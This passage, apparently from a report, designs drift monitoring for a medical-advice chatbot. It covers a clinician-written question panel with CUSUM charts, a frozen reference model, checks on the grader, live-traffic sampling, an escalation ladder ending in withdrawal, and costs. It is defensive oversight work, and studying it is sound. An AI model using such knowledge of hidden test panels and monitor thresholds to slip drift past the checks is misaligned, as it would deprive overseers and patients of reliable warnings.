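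A fixed baseline can become outdated, however. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate if deployed AI agents learn or face changing inputs. A new guideline can also make January's advice wrong. The tester should change the baseline only after clinicians approve the new advice, record the date and reason, and keep reporting the total change since January. Automatic weekly updates would add each small change to the baseline without anyone having reviewed it.

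### A combined design

No single test covers all the causes of drift, so a full design needs several. Checks of the model's outputs that take little compute, such as log-probability tracking, can run every hour and trigger an early re-test. Slower tests then measure the advice itself.

Suppose a monitoring team builds a question panel covering all 60 combinations of ten medical topics and six patient groups. Clinicians write 100 stories per topic, and the team makes six versions of each, one per group. The team submits every version to the finished product twice a week, using the product's own settings, instructions and medical sources. That gives 200 answers a week for each combination, or 12,000 in total. Some stories should include an earlier conversation, because patients' chat histories can influence later advice.

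Each combination gets its own CUSUM chart. Li's test results support this separation. When a mild decline was confined to one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three budgets, but one that tracked each topic separately did. A second chart for each combination could track a rise in emergency advice, but it would more than double the number of false alarms.

The team should keep the stories unpublished so that models don't learn the answers. A hosted model's provider still receives the questions every week, so the team should also replace some stories regularly. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, likewise recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one.

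However, replacing stories can hide slow drift, because the new baselines may include drift that has already happened. If the team replaced a tenth of the panel each quarter and used each new story's first results as its baseline, no January baselines would be left after two and a half years. To avoid this, the team could keep half of the stories permanently and use them to adjust the baselines of new ones. For example, if the advice rate on the permanent stories has fallen by two percentage points since January and a new story starts at 85%, the team would set its baseline to 87%. This assumes that the new story would have drifted as much as the permanent ones, so the permanent stories remain the best evidence of long-term change.

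**The frozen reference model.** A frozen reference model is an unchanged copy of a model that answers the same questions alongside the live one. It plays the part of the unrelated pairs in vaccine studies, because its advice should not drift:

| Live system | Frozen model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The live model, its instructions or its sources changed |
| Changes | Changes in the same way | The questions, the test software or the grading changed |
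| Stays the same | Changes | A fault in the test may be hiding real drift |

A hospital can freeze an open-weights model on its own computers. For a hosted model, it can use a version-pinned endpoint until the provider retires that version. Before then, it should run the old version and its replacement side by side for several weeks. Running a different kind of open model can still reveal faults in the test software, though a new grader might treat the two models' writing styles differently.

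The team therefore also needs stored answers that people have graded. Li's method gives some of these to the grading model at regular intervals and uses a betting test to detect changes in its scores. With 200 stored answers, one after every five ordinary answers, it detected a real version change in all 60 runs on one dataset. With 50 stored answers, one after every 20, it detected the change in only four runs. The checks have to be frequent enough to detect a faulty grader before it causes a false alarm about the live system.

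**Live traffic sample.** Each month, the team also grades a random sample of real conversations and adjusts the results to a fixed case mix. This can reveal changes that the panel misses, such as new topics and new ways of asking questions. The team should analyze any outcome data separately, because they arrive late. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone et al., 2025) reports that some US vaccine studies waited 12 weeks for records to become complete enough to test.

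Tracking the advice rate may also miss a change that nobody anticipated. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a betting test that learns what to look for. Before each new document, the test uses the earlier ones to predict how the text has changed. It then bets on that prediction, comparing the new document with 30 from before monitoring began.

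Zhou and colleagues tried the test on notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. The adaptive versions detected the update much sooner than monitors that looked for a change chosen in advance. One version used a language model to express its guesses as yes-or-no questions. The answers showed that doctors had to restructure the notes or remove unnecessary material less often after the update, so it seems to have been an improvement. Such a test could detect that a chatbot had stopped mentioning when to seek help, but it could also flag a harmless change in style.

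### Sixty charts and a ladder of responses

One chart with a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every three years, but 60 charts together give one about every three weeks. Raising every threshold to 9.1 would bring the whole panel back to about one false alarm every three years. It would also increase the average delay in detecting a three-point fall from about four weeks to nine.

Keeping the lower threshold and re-testing after each alarm is usually better. If the team knows the January rate accurately, about 670 new answers give an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 90% to 87%, with a 5% chance of confirming a false alarm. The re-test would then confirm a false alarm about once a year. It has to use new answers because those that set off the alarm may have been unusually poor by chance. An inaccurate baseline would affect both the alarm and the re-test, so re-testing can't correct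 it.

The team should agree in advance on what happens next. A possible ladder has five steps:

| Step | When to take it | What to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test | A chart crosses its threshold | Collect 670 new answers for that topic and group | 1 day |
| Diagnose | The re-test confirms the change | Check the frozen model, the grader, the provider's notices and recent edits; compare groups and topics | 3 days |
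| Review | The live system has changed | Clinicians compare old and new replies with the dates hidden | 1 week |
| Restrict | The new advice is worse | Restore the earlier version or instructions, or send questions on that topic to a nurse | 1 day |
| Withdraw | The risk is serious and no safe version is available | Switch off the feature for that topic, or entirely, and tell users and any regulator | Immediately |

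When investigating an alarm, the team should also examine groups whose charts have not raised one. Rasmussen (2018) makes a similar recommendation for hospital deaths, because a CUSUM chart can signal a change without showing its cause. If advice to women has worsened and advice to men seems steady, the team should directly estimate the change in the gap between them.

The team should be able to skip steps when the fall is large. If emergency advice fell to 75%, the same chart would typically raise an alarm after about 125 answers, which is less than a week's supply. The team could then restore the previous version while it looked for the cause. When the fall is small, a hasty withdrawal could do more harm than the drift, especially if patients would have no other source of advice at night.

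### Cost, blind spots and who could run each part

The panel's 12,000 weekly answers would cost about $5 at the average price Young and Matthews paid, though larger models and longer answers could cost many times more. If clinicians needed 15 minutes to write and check each story, the first 1,000 would take 250 hours.

| Part | Running cost | Main blind spots | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
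| Hourly check of the model | Often a few dollars a year or less | Changes in instructions, sources and patients; whether the advice is worse | Anyone with access to the API |
| Question panel with CUSUM charts | About $5 a week, plus clinicians' time for new stories | Cases and wording outside the panel; very slow drift | The maker, a group of hospitals or an independent laboratory |
| Frozen reference model | About as much again, or the cost of a local server | Faults that affect only the live model's style of answer | The company that owns the model, or a hospital with an open model |
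| Monthly sample of live traffic | About 13 hours of clinicians' time for 400 replies | Small patient groups; differences that the records omit | The maker or hospital that holds the records |

The company that owns the model is best placed to run the whole design because it can freeze an exact copy, holds the conversations, and can restore an earlier version. But it has a commercial reason to set lenient thresholds, so an outside group should keep at least part of the panel and publish the results.

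Outsiders can already run a panel through an API, but the consumer app may use different instructions, memory and sources. To measure the advice patients get, outsiders would need permission to run the panel through the app.
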